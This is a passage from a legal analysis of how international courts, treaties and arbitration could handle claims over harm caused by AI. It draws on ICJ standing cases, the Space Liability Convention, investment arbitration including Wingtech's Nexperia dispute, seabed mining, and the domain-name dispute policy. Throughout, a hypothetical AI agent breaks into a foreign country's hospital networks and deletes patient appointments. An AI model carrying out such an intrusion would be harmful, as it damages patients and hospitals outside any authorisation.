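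*Separate opinion of Judge Skotnikov* contrasted this broad reasoning with a narrower basis for the claim, Belgium's own involvement. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur* denied that Senegal owed all the parties a duty that Belgium could sue to enforce. Senegal lost, and in 2016 a special court in Dakar convicted Habré.

Belgium also lost part of its case. The Court refused to hear its claim that Senegal had broken customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding, because the two states had no dispute over customary law when Belgium filed. Belgium's diplomatic notes had mentioned only the Convention against Torture. A government preparing an AI claim should therefore make each of its complaints clear in writing before it sues.

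### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia had no connection with the Rohingya, but in November 2019 it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention's dispute clause, with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. It based its standing solely on being a party to the convention.

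Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue, and only for its own nationals. It said that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, the state most affected, and that since Bangladesh had opted out of the dispute clause, a state with no injury should not be able to sue either. The ICJ (2022) rejected these arguments by fifteen votes to one. It held that any party may enforce the convention's common duties, whatever the victims' nationality, and noted that victims of genocide are often nationals of the state that commits it. Bangladesh's opt-out did not affect other parties' right to sue. Myanmar itself had not opted out, so The Gambia did not face the consent problem that had defeated Congo's case against Rwanda.

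Myanmar also denied that there was a dispute, arguing that it had never answered The Gambia's specific accusations. The Court held that a state cannot avoid a case by staying silent, and it inferred that Myanmar rejected the accusations because it failed to reply to a diplomatic note within a month. The same defence would probably fail for a government that ignored a formal complaint about its AI developers.

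On 19 November 2026 the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against any state. It also held that The Gambia could seek reparations on behalf of Rohingya victims, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). In 2012 and 2022 the judges had mentioned only establishing and ending a breach, so the ruling extends what an uninjured claimant can obtain. Myanmar must report within two years on the restitution it has made and on proposed compensation, but the judges left the amount for later, according to *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). The six dissenters mainly disputed whether the evidence proved an intent to destroy the group, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

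### The argument against shared standing

Xue Hanqin, a Chinese judge who had also dissented in *Belgium v. Senegal*, cast the only vote against The Gambia's standing in 2022. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue*, she argued that a claimant needs a territorial, national or other link to the acts it complains of, unless a treaty expressly says otherwise. Without such a link, in her view, the case becomes a public-interest action, and the Court's procedures are not suited to those.

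Xue's main evidence was the drafting of the Genocide Convention in 1948. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed a clause letting "any of the High Contracting Parties" bring a dispute to the Court. India feared that unfriendly states would make vague accusations, and the drafters adopted its alternative wording, "any of the parties to the dispute". Xue read this as a deliberate restriction. The Gambia called it an editorial change, and the majority held that the phrase does not limit which parties can have a dispute. Xue conceded that the drafters had barely discussed the word "disputes", so the record does not clearly support either side.

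She also disputed the majority's point that a special-interest requirement would often leave nobody able to sue. Sixteen states had opted out of the convention's dispute clause, and the Court had always respected those opt-outs even though they had the same effect. This is a good reply to the claim that every duty must have an enforcer. But a state that opts out does so openly, whereas Myanmar had accepted the clause and was asking the Court to read a limit into it.

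Xue's practical objections would also apply to AI. Several parties could sue the same state in turn over the same acts, because a judgment binds only the two sides in the case. A claimant with no link to the events would also struggle to investigate them. The Gambia overcame this with help from the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, which supplied 40 witness statements and a series of analytical reports. A distant state that accused Estria of letting a company skip safety tests would need a similar source for the company's records.

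### Whether an AI treaty would create shared duties

States have not concluded a treaty on catastrophic AI risk, so courts have not had to decide whether one would create duties owed to every party. The ICJ's reasoning in the two cases suggests that at least some of the duties in such a treaty would be. A duty to test the most capable models before release, for example, would protect all the parties from the same accident, and no state would have an injury to sue over until the accident happened. If states had to wait for damage before suing, they could not enforce the duty while it could still prevent harm.

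The argument is weaker where a treaty sets out an exchange. If Estria promised Norland advanced chips in return for inspections and then failed to deliver the chips, Norland would be the injured state, and the other parties would have little reason to complain. The two cases also concern atrocities, which could be a reason not to extend them to technology, but the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change described duties under the climate treaties as owed to all the parties.

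A limit on the computing power used in training could support a still stronger claim. Article 42 of the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility treats every party as injured when one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission was thinking of disarmament treaties, under which each state holds back because the rest do. If Estria secretly exceeded a shared limit on training runs, every other party would have given up an advantage that Estria kept, and each could claim as an injured state.

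Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid most of this argument with one sentence: "Any party may refer to the Court an alleged breach of Articles 4 to 9 by another party, whether or not it or its nationals have suffered harm." Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Xue pointed to, similarly lets any party refer an alleged breach by another to the European Court of Human Rights. Governments that wanted fewer AI cases could limit the right to "a party that has suffered damage". With either version, drafters should also settle whether an uninjured claimant can seek compensation and who would receive it. The ICJ took seven years from The Gambia's application to settle that point under the Genocide Convention.

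### How a state answers for a private developer

A claimant with standing must still show that the respondent state itself did something wrong, which is harder when a private company released the system. The claimant can argue that the company's conduct counts as the respondent's own (attribution), or that the respondent failed to exercise due diligence, meaning that it did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm from activity on its territory.

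The ILC's 2001 articles set out the main grounds for attribution, and courts often rely on them although they are not a treaty. Article 4 covers state organs, such as an army or a ministry. Article 5 covers companies that exercise public powers, such as one that runs border checks under a statute. Under Article 8, a state answers for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. Under Article 11, it answers for conduct that it later adopts as its own. Iran's responsibility for the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran rested partly on such adoption. The ICJ attributed the students' continued occupation to Iran after Iran's leaders had endorsed it, but did not attribute the initial attack.

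The ICJ reads Article 8 narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Nicaraguan rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because there was no proof of effective US control over the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, Norland could not attribute a developer's conduct to Estria merely because Estria had subsidised the company, bought its models or approved their release. Norland would need evidence that Estrian officials had directed or controlled the intrusion itself.

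Whether a state has exercised due diligence depends on what its government knew and what it could have done. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the Court held Albania responsible after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1941), a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in the United States caused by fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia. States that sponsor deep-sea mining companies have a comparable duty to supervise them.

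The Myanmar judgment used both approaches. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that Myanmar did not dispute that its soldiers' acts were its own. Where civilians took part alongside the soldiers, the Court found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide. According to Akin, the duty to prevent genocide begins once a state knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk, and how much the state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved.

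The standard of proof also differed. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to Aceris Law, but for the failures to prevent and punish genocide it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. It was also more willing to draw inferences about facts that only Myanmar could know, though it did not shift the burden of proof. If a court took the same approach outside genocide cases, it would help a claimant whose evidence lay in a foreign company's test results and server logs.

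Norland would therefore do better to argue, over the deleted hospital appointments, that Estria had failed to supervise. It would have to show that Estrian regulators knew or should have known that the agent could break into networks, had the power to restrict it and did not take reasonable steps. Estria could reply that it had followed normal practice for a new technology, and without a treaty specifying tests or monitoring, Norland might struggle to show what more the law required. Governments also disagree about whether the general duty applies online. France and the Netherlands regard it as binding in cyberspace, while the United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific rule there.

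Norland might also win without being paid. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, though it did not attribute the killings to Serbia. It awarded Bosnia no compensation, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia would have stopped the genocide if it had tried. Norland would likewise have to show that proper supervision would have stopped the agent. If Norland could attribute the intrusion to Estria, it would need to prove only that the intrusion caused the loss.

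### The Space Liability Convention and Cosmos 954

The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays for the launch, or whose territory or facility is used for it. The claimant does not have to prove fault, and the launching state is liable whether the object belongs to a government or a company.

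The procedure is open only to states and, on certain conditions, to intergovernmental organisations. It works as follows:

1. The state whose territory, property or nationals suffered damage presents a claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If the victims' own state does not claim, the state where the damage occurred may do so, and after that the state where the victims permanently live. Neither the claimant state nor the victims need to try the launching state's courts first, but the state cannot claim while someone is pursuing the same damage there.
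2. The two governments negotiate. If they have not settled within a year of the claimant giving notice that it has submitted its documents, either side can demand a claims commission.
3. Each side appoints one member and they choose the chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to choose one. If one side refuses to appoint its member, the chair can decide the case alone.
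4. The commission decides whether compensation is due and how much, normally within a year. Its decision binds the parties only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

A respondent therefore cannot prevent an award, but it can refuse to be bound by one. A few states, including Canada and Austria, have declared that they will treat awards as binding in disputes with any state that does the same.

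Canada made the best-known claim. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over a vast area of northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. A year later Canada claimed 6,041,174.70 dollars under the convention and general international law, leaving out expenses it would have paid anyway, such as regular salaries. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars, about half the claim, in full settlement. It did not admit liability in the settlement, and the two governments never set up a commission.

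Canada was paid without having to prove how the reactor had failed, though one settlement cannot show how well the procedure works. Canada's difficulty was largely with the definition of damage, which covers death, injury, harm to health and loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. An AI convention with the same definition would cover a patient who died because a hospital's systems were down, but it might not cover stolen files or the cost of rebuilding a network. Drafters would also have to decide which state takes the place of the launching state, since one country may train a model, another may host it and a company in a third may instruct it.

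### The case for and against leaving claims to states

A government that sues answers to its own public for the cost and the diplomatic consequences, which gives it a reason to drop weak claims. The rules it argues for would also apply to it. If Norland persuades a court that governments must monitor every powerful AI agent on their territory, Norland must monitor the agents on its own territory too. Private claimants do not face that constraint, and an international court open to every chatbot user might receive more complaints than it could review.

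Yet the same caution can leave serious harm without a claimant. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, fallout forced farmers across Europe to destroy food, but no government brought an international claim against the Soviet Union. Several affected countries ran nuclear plants themselves and had reason to avoid a precedent that others could use against them. Countries with large AI companies would have a similar incentive. Others may be reluctant to bring a claim because their hospitals and banks depend on foreign models, and the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models showed how quickly a government can cut off access.

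Victims whose government does sue can wait a long time. Guinea went to the ICJ in 1998 on behalf of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had jailed and expelled. In 2012 the Court awarded Guinea 95,000 US dollars for his injuries. It had earlier refused to let Guinea claim on behalf of his companies, because they were Congolese.

People harmed by a developer in their own country have even less chance under diplomatic protection, because their government would have to sue itself. The Space Liability Convention also excludes the launching state's nationals. If the treaty contains shared duties, another state can bring the claim, as The Gambia did for the Rohingya. But The Gambia had money from an organisation of 57 states and evidence from UN investigators. A small state bringing an AI case for other countries' citizens would need similar help and would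 risk angering a country whose AI systems it uses.

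## Developers as claimants and as respondents

A developer can sometimes bring a claim before an international body without its government acting for it. More than 2,000 investment treaties let foreign companies sue a state in their own names, and the law of the sea gives seabed mining companies access to a special chamber of judges. These arrangements let companies challenge public decisions, but a company's right to sue a state does not mean it has agreed to be sued for harm it causes. The company must itself consent to that, usually in a contract or as a condition of a licence.

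### How a company sues a state under an investment treaty

In a typical investment treaty, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Each state also consents to arbitration through a standing offer in the treaty, which a company accepts by filing a claim. The company's home government need not approve the claim and cannot settle it. The first steps can be quick. A subsidiary of ExxonMobil filed a request for arbitration against the Netherlands on 30 September 2024, and ICSID registered it three weeks later, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3*.

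Suppose an Estrian developer owns a data centre and a research office in Norland, and Norland suspends the developer's newest model after it fails a safety test. The developer notifies Norland of the dispute and waits out the treaty's negotiating period, often six months. It then files a claim, and each side usually appoints one of the three arbitrators. Most treaties do not require the developer to try Norland's courts first. If the developer wins, the tribunal will normally award money and leave the suspension in place.

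The developer must have an investment in Norland. ICSID tribunals generally look for a commitment of money or other resources, made over time and at some risk. A data centre would qualify, but a company that only sold Norland customers access to a model running in Estria might have nothing the treaty protects. A company refused its first licence may also be unprotected, since most treaties do not cover investments that a company only hoped to make. In 2002 a tribunal dismissed a claim by Mihaly, an American company, for money it had spent preparing a power project in Sri Lanka that never went ahead.

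Companies have done better when a state refused to renew an existing permit. Mexico declined to renew the licence of a hazardous waste landfill owned by Tecmed, a Spanish company. In 2003 a tribunal found that officials had responded mainly to local political opposition and that the site's breaches of its permit were minor, so it ordered Mexico to pay about 5.5 million dollars. A developer whose licence lapsed after a public outcry would probably cite that award.

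No suitable treaty covers many of the most likely AI disputes. The United States has no treaty with China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan or India that lets its companies start investor-state arbitration. The EU's Court of Justice has held that such arbitration between an investor from one member state and another member state is incompatible with EU law. The German energy company Uniper sued the Netherlands over its phase-out of coal power, but German courts declared the arbitration inadmissible and Uniper ended it in March 2023, according to *Uniper SE, Uniper Benelux Holding B.V. and Uniper Benelux N.V.*, a case summary on arbitration.org. A 1.4 billion euro claim by RWE, another German company, ended the same way, according to LexisNexis' *RWE’s €1.4bn ICSID ECT claim against the Netherlands discontinued* (2024). Some companies file such claims anyway, as ExxonMobil did through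 a Belgian subsidiary. Mistral AI, a French company, would still face a serious obstacle in suing Germany that a Chinese developer would not face.

A company whose home country has no investment treaty with the host state can sometimes route its investment through a country that has one, if it does so early enough. In 2011, after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary and then sued under Australia's investment treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights because the company had reorganised after the dispute became foreseeable. AI developers can already foresee regulation in most large markets, so a similar move today might come too late.

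### Wingtech's claim over Nexperia

The nearest technology case is that of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that Wingtech, a listed Chinese company, bought in 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to forbid Nexperia to relocate parts of its business or dismiss executives without permission. The next day Nexperia itself petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam appeal court that handles company disputes. According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), the judges suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia's holding company with an administrator. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The minister suspended his order in November 2025 without revoking it, but the court's measures continued.

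An investment treaty between China and the Netherlands has been in force since August 2004 (Overheid.nl, *Agreement on encouragement and reciprocal protection of investments*). Article 10(3) allows an investor from one state to take the other to arbitration. *A Crash Foretold*, Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the minister's order, identifies three claims that Wingtech could make.

1. *Indirect expropriation.* A state can expropriate a company without taking title to it, for instance by replacing its managers, if the owner suffers a "substantial deprivation" of its rights. The order gave the minister a power to block or reverse decisions. When the analysis appeared, he had not used it, so the claim looked doubtful.
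2. *Unfair treatment.* The treaty requires fair and equitable treatment, which tribunals take to include a reasonably stable and predictable legal framework. The emergency law was already in force when Wingtech invested, so Wingtech could have foreseen that a minister might use it. But the law was written for war and related emergencies, and applying it to a supply of ordinary chips stretched its terms. Even an unlawful order would not necessarily breach the treaty. An earlier tribunal required something as serious as "a blatant disregard of the applicable law".
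3. *Free transfer.* Investors may move their capital out of the country. Wingtech could argue that this covers machinery and intellectual property, because a tribunal once applied a similar clause to ships that Pakistan had detained.

The third claim would particularly interest an AI developer, whose most valuable asset is a set of model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. A government that stopped a foreign owner from copying the weights to servers abroad would restrict a transfer worth far more than the data centre.

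The treaty has no national security exception, so the Netherlands would have to argue necessity under general international law by showing that it faced a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and had no other way to protect it. Wolters Kluwer points out that China's export restrictions could support either side. The restrictions showed how exposed European carmakers were, but also that China could interrupt supplies whether or not the order stood, which casts doubt on the order as a remedy.

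Wingtech puts its losses and those of its investors at more than 8 billion dollars. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*, thinks Wingtech is unlikely to recover that much, partly because the court intervened almost immediately after the minister and may have caused more of the damage than the minister did. Judges are state organs, so the Netherlands could be responsible for their measures too. But tribunals seldom find that a court ruling breached a treaty unless the proceedings were seriously unfair and the investor had used the appeals reasonably open to it. Wingtech was still appealing in November 2026.

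Wingtech has threatened treaty arbitration against the Netherlands but may not have started it. Wolters Kluwer mentions reports that Wingtech had filed a notice under the treaty, which started a six-month cooling-off period. On 11 May 2026, at about the time that period ended, IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) still wrote that Wingtech "intends to initiate" proceedings. Later that month The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* treated the treaty claim as separate and conditional. An ICSID list of case developments up to 28 July shows no case by Wingtech against the Netherlands, but the list is incomplete and arbitration outside ICSID can stay confidential. In November, Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* referred to an $8 billion lawsuit against the Dutch government, without naming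 a tribunal. In July the Chinese and Dutch trade ministers had agreed to encourage the companies to negotiate, according to MLex's *China, Netherlands support talks to resolve Nexperia-Wingtech dispute* (2026).

Meanwhile, the companies are suing each other in national courts. In Guangdong, Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives for a provisional 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars, under a Chinese law against foreign sanctions. It also asked the court to order them to get the Dutch measures lifted or hand over Nexperia's subsidiaries without payment. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others in Amsterdam for 2 billion dollars, according to Wingtech's account in The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. On 2 November 2026, a court in Dongguan barred Nexperia's overseas entities from disposing of the disputed shares and core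 assets. Nine days later, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims within a week or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech considers the ruling to have no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Neither court can easily enforce its orders in the other's country, because China and the Netherlands have no treaty on recognising each other's civil judgments, as Tian Yu (2026) explains on the Chinese business site Huxiu. An arbitral award would be easier to enforce, because both countries belong to the ICSID Convention and to the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts in more than 170 states enforce foreign arbitral awards.

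### Whether such claims deter safety rules

Critics of investment treaties fear that a government will delay or weaken a safety rule if foreign companies can claim billions in compensation over it. New Zealand's tobacco policy offers some support for this. The government announced plain packaging in 2013 but waited to see how the challenges to Australia's law turned out, and did not pass its own law until 2016.

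Awards can also far exceed what the investor spent. A Pakistani province refused a mining lease to Tethyan Copper, which had spent about 220 million dollars on exploration. In 2019 a tribunal based compensation on the mine's expected profits and ordered Pakistan to pay nearly 6 billion dollars, including interest. Investors value AI developers largely on expected profits too, so a small country that shut down a foreign developer could face a claim for many times what the developer had spent there.

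Yet states have a good record of defending general health and environmental rules. Methanex, a Canadian company, lost a challenge to California's ban on a petrol additive in 2005. The tribunal reasoned that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process does not expropriate an investment, unless the government had specifically promised not to regulate. Chemtura, an American company, lost a similar case against Canada over a pesticide in 2010. Philip Morris lost to Uruguay in 2016 over cigarette warnings and had to pay 7 million dollars towards Uruguay's costs. But Bloomberg Philanthropies had also helped Uruguay with those costs, and another small state might not find a sponsor.

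By these precedents, a law requiring every developer to pass the same published tests before release would probably survive a developer's challenge. A minister's order suspending one foreign model under an old emergency law, after pressure from an ally, would be harder to defend. The Dutch government did suspend its Nexperia order, but China's export restrictions and the diplomacy that followed explain the suspension better than the threat of arbitration does.

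Treaty exceptions do not fully protect governments from companies' claims. In *Devas v. India* (2016), India relied on an essential security exception to defend its cancellation of a deal that gave a company satellite spectrum. The tribunal accepted the defence for the 60% of the spectrum reserved for military needs and found India liable for the remaining 40%. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), a Canadian mining company challenged restrictions on mining in a high mountain ecosystem. Most of the tribunal held that Colombia could still owe compensation for measures that the treaty's environmental exception allowed. In 2024, the company received nothing because it had not proved any loss.

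Governments can write treaties that protect their regulations more firmly from investor claims. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership lets a member block such claims against its tobacco control measures. A treaty could do the same for AI safety measures, if it defined them tightly enough that a government could not use the label to shut out foreign competitors.

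### A court for seabed mining companies

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has the most complete model for giving companies access to a treaty body. No state owns the deep seabed beyond national waters, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. To mine, a company needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, hears disputes about this system.

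Article 187 of the convention lists the disputes. Some are between states, or between a state and the Authority. A company can be a party to these:

- a dispute with the other party to its contract about what the contract or work plan requires;
- a dispute about acts of the other party that relate to seabed activities and are directed at the company or directly affect its legitimate interests;
- a complaint that the Authority refused it a contract, or a legal question that arose while they were negotiating one, provided that the company has a sponsor and has met the application conditions;
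- a claim that the Authority owes it damages for wrongful acts.

Either party can send a question that concerns only the contract to commercial arbitration. The arbitrators must then refer any question about what the convention's seabed rules mean to the Chamber, so that one set of judges interprets them.

States accept the jurisdiction of the Seabed Disputes Chamber by joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A mining company agrees in its application to follow the seabed rules and the decisions of the International Seabed Authority's organs. As a result, a company can challenge the refusal of its application without first persuading the Authority to appear. China usually avoids courts with compulsory jurisdiction but has accepted the Chamber's, and its contractors hold several exploration contracts.

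When a company is a party to a case, the Chamber must notify the company's sponsoring state, which may submit statements. If the company sues another state, that state may ask the sponsoring state to appear on the company's behalf.

Under Article 189, the Chamber may decide whether the Authority exceeded its powers, misused them or broke a contract, and it may award damages. It may not substitute its own discretion for the Authority's or strike down the Authority's regulations. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest courts.

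### The 2011 opinion on sponsoring states

No company used the Chamber in its first 25 years. Its one major decision in that time was an advisory opinion that the Authority's Council requested in 2010. Nauru, a Pacific island state, had sponsored a mining company and worried that an accident could cost it more than it could pay. The Council asked what duties sponsors have, when they are liable, and what measures they must take.

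The Chamber answered unanimously in February 2011. A sponsor must do its best to make the company comply, but it does not guarantee the result. The judges gave this duty of due diligence more content than general international law does. A sponsor must pass laws and set up ways to enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. The standard rises with the risk of the activity, and measures that were once adequate may become inadequate as scientific knowledge improves.

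Sponsors also have direct duties, whatever the company does. They must apply a precautionary approach, require best environmental practice, ensure that the company assesses its environmental impact, and let people harmed by the company seek compensation in the sponsors' courts. In principle rich and poor sponsors have the same duties, because the judges feared that companies would otherwise register in countries with weaker requirements.

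A sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. If a sponsor did everything required and the company cannot pay for all the damage, nobody has to cover the rest. The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

### Applying the seabed model to a licensed AI developer

Suppose states created an AI agency that licensed training runs above a certain size, and Estria sponsored a developer's application. The developer could sue the agency over a refusal, and Estria would have to supervise the developer under national law. After the hospital intrusion, Norland could argue that Estria's supervision fell short of a standard judges had already defined.

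| Seabed mining | Counterpart for AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The Authority grants contracts for an area that no state owns | An agency licenses large training runs | Developers work on national territory, under national law, with chips they own or rent |
| A company needs a sponsor, and a second if another state's nationals control it | The developer's home state sponsors it, with the parent company's state if different | Several states may host, train, fund or adapt one model |
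| A company can challenge a refused contract | A developer can challenge a refused licence | A mineral deposit will still be there after a two-year case, but a model may be obsolete |
| The company pays for damage from its wrongful acts | The developer pays for damage its system causes | Users can modify a released model, which makes the cause harder to prove |
| Judges leave the Authority's discretion alone | Judges leave the agency's safety judgments alone | Safety judgments could be most of what a developer wants to contest |

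The Authority generally may not carry out a fine, suspension or termination until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to use its legal remedies. The exception is an emergency order to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. An AI agency would need a wider exception, because an AI agent that is breaking into networks can do most of its damage in days. The developer could seek compensation afterwards if the agency had acted without grounds.

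The first row of the table describes the hardest problem. States could give the Authority control of the seabed because none of them was giving up territory, but the United States and China would have to give up powers over companies on their own soil to an AI agency.

### How a company agrees to answer claims

Article 187 lets the Authority proceed against a mining company over its contract, but a fishing crew whose catch the company had ruined could not use the Chamber. Investment treaties are narrower and normally let only the investor sue. If the treaty allows counterclaims, or the parties agree to them, the state can seek damages, but only after the investor has filed, so a developer could avoid a counterclaim by not suing. Ecuador won about $42 million this way from the oil company Burlington in 2017 and about $54 million from Perenco in 2019, for environmental damage.

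A claimant needs a developer's consent to bring a case against it, and a government or supplier can ask for that consent in return for something the developer wants. Norland might put this condition in its licence for advanced models: "The licensee agrees that the Tribunal may decide any claim by a person harmed in Norland by a serious incident involving a licensed system." The hospital group never signed a contract with the developer, but it could accept this offer by filing a claim, much as an investor accepts a state's offer to arbitrate in a treaty. Clothing brands have also agreed by contract to arbitrate with unions.

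If only a local sales subsidiary signed such a clause, a claimant could win and have nothing to collect, so Norland should require the parent company's signature or a guarantee. The consent should also outlast the licence, because otherwise a developer could surrender its licence after an accident and leave the hospital without a tribunal to hear its claim.

The New York Convention would help the hospital collect from a developer's assets abroad. The United States and China both belong to it, but each applies it only to relationships it regards as commercial under its own law. A hospital's claim might qualify more easily than a patient's.

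National courts do not always enforce arbitration clauses. In 2024 a Chinese engineering company sued a foreign customer that had stopped paying it because of American sanctions. The Nanjing Maritime Court took the case although the contract provided for arbitration and foreign law, according to the law firm Orrick. The court had already seized the customer's ship, and the parties settled within 39 days. A developer that cut off a Chinese customer on its own government's orders could face a similar suit, whatever its contract provided.

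### The domain-name policy

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) shows how consent by contract works on a large scale. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates the internet's address system, adopted it in 1999 to deal with people who register addresses that imitate trademarks. ICANN requires registrars, the companies that sell addresses such as those ending in .com, to include the policy in every customer's contract. Anyone who registers a .com address therefore agrees to answer complaints from trademark owners anywhere in the world.

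A trademark owner files a complaint with an approved provider, most often the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in Geneva. The owner must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. The holder has 20 days to respond. One or three panellists decide the case on written submissions, normally within 14 days of their appointment. If the complaint succeeds, the registrar cancels the domain name or transfers it to the owner of the trademark, unless the holder goes to court within ten business days. WIPO alone now receives about 6,000 complaints a year.

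The policy works even when the holder lives abroad or never replies, because the registrar controls the asset and can change the record. For AI, the closest equivalent to a registrar is a cloud company that rents out computing power. Governments could require cloud companies to put a dispute clause in their contracts with developers and to suspend access for any developer that ignored an award.

This would reach a smaller share of the most important developers than the domain-name policy does of website owners. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to cut off its own access. Suspension also would not delete copies of a model that others had already downloaded.

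The domain-name panels also have an easier task. They compare a name with a trademark, look at how the holder used the address, and award no damages. A tribunal deciding whether a developer should pay for lost hospital records would need server logs, test results, expert witnesses and probably a hearing. A fast procedure decided on written submissions might suit a narrow question, such as whether a developer had reported an incident on time.

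### Whether consent required for access is still consent

A developer that must accept a tribunal's jurisdiction or lose its computing power has little real choice. Courts have dealt with this problem in sport. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had to accept the jurisdiction of the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland to compete internationally. That court upheld the two-year ban she received in 2009 over abnormal blood values.

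The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), because her only alternative was to give up competing professionally. The arbitration was still valid, but the arbitrators had to provide the guarantees of a fair trial, including an independent tribunal and a public hearing. A majority of the judges found the CAS independent enough, but the court held that its refusal of a public hearing had violated her rights. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a football case, that courts in member states must be able to check whether CAS awards comply with basic EU rules.

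By the same reasoning, a government could require a developer to accept an AI tribunal, but not one whose members depended on the government or on the developer's competitors. How much the developer stands to lose would also matter. A company that can leave Norland's market and do business elsewhere has a better alternative than Pechstein had, but one that would lose all access to advanced chips may not. Everyone who wants a .com address must accept the domain-name policy's procedure, but a holder who loses can go to court, and an AI scheme with a similar safeguard would be easier to defend.

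A developer already established in Norland when the condition took effect might challenge it under an investment treaty. Norland's best answer would be that it had never promised to leave the rules unchanged and that it applied the condition to its own companies too. Estria might also complain at the WTO that the condition restricted trade in services.

### Developers outside the scheme

A licence condition binds only the companies that want the licence. A developer can decline to enter Norland and publish its model's weights on a foreign website, where people in Norland can download them. If someone in Norland then uses the model to damage a hospital, Norland cannot bring the developer before the tribunal, because the developer has not agreed to the tribunal's jurisdiction. Norland can still restrict the companies that host or deploy the model locally. The domain-name policy has similar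 gaps. It does not cover German .de addresses, for instance, so a trademark owner with a complaint about one has to go to court.

Seabed mining shows what can happen when a large country stays outside a treaty. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters, and within days an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. Other subsidiaries of the firm held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority objected that only it could authorise mining there, but it had no contract with the American subsidiary, and the United States had not accepted the jurisdiction of the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

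A frontier developer under an AI agency could make the same move if a major AI power did not join. Member states could respond by closing their markets to unlicensed models, or by requiring cloud companies on their territory to refuse unlicensed training runs. The EU already uses market access in a milder form. Its AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative before selling there, so regulators have someone to contact. Appointing a representative does not amount to consenting to an international tribunal, and a developer with enough customers elsewhere can still stay away.

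## Affected people and organisations as claimants

Suppose the Estrian agent deleted the booking for a Norland patient's operation, and her condition worsened while she waited for a new date. She has no investment in Estria and no contract with the developer. Her government could bring a claim for her injury through diplomatic protection, but it could also decline. Some treaties let people file claims themselves, but nearly always against a state, so the patient would have to accuse a government of failing to protect her rather than the developer of harming her. States have granted this access on very different terms, and several have withdrawn it after rulings they disliked.

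### How Europe made petition compulsory

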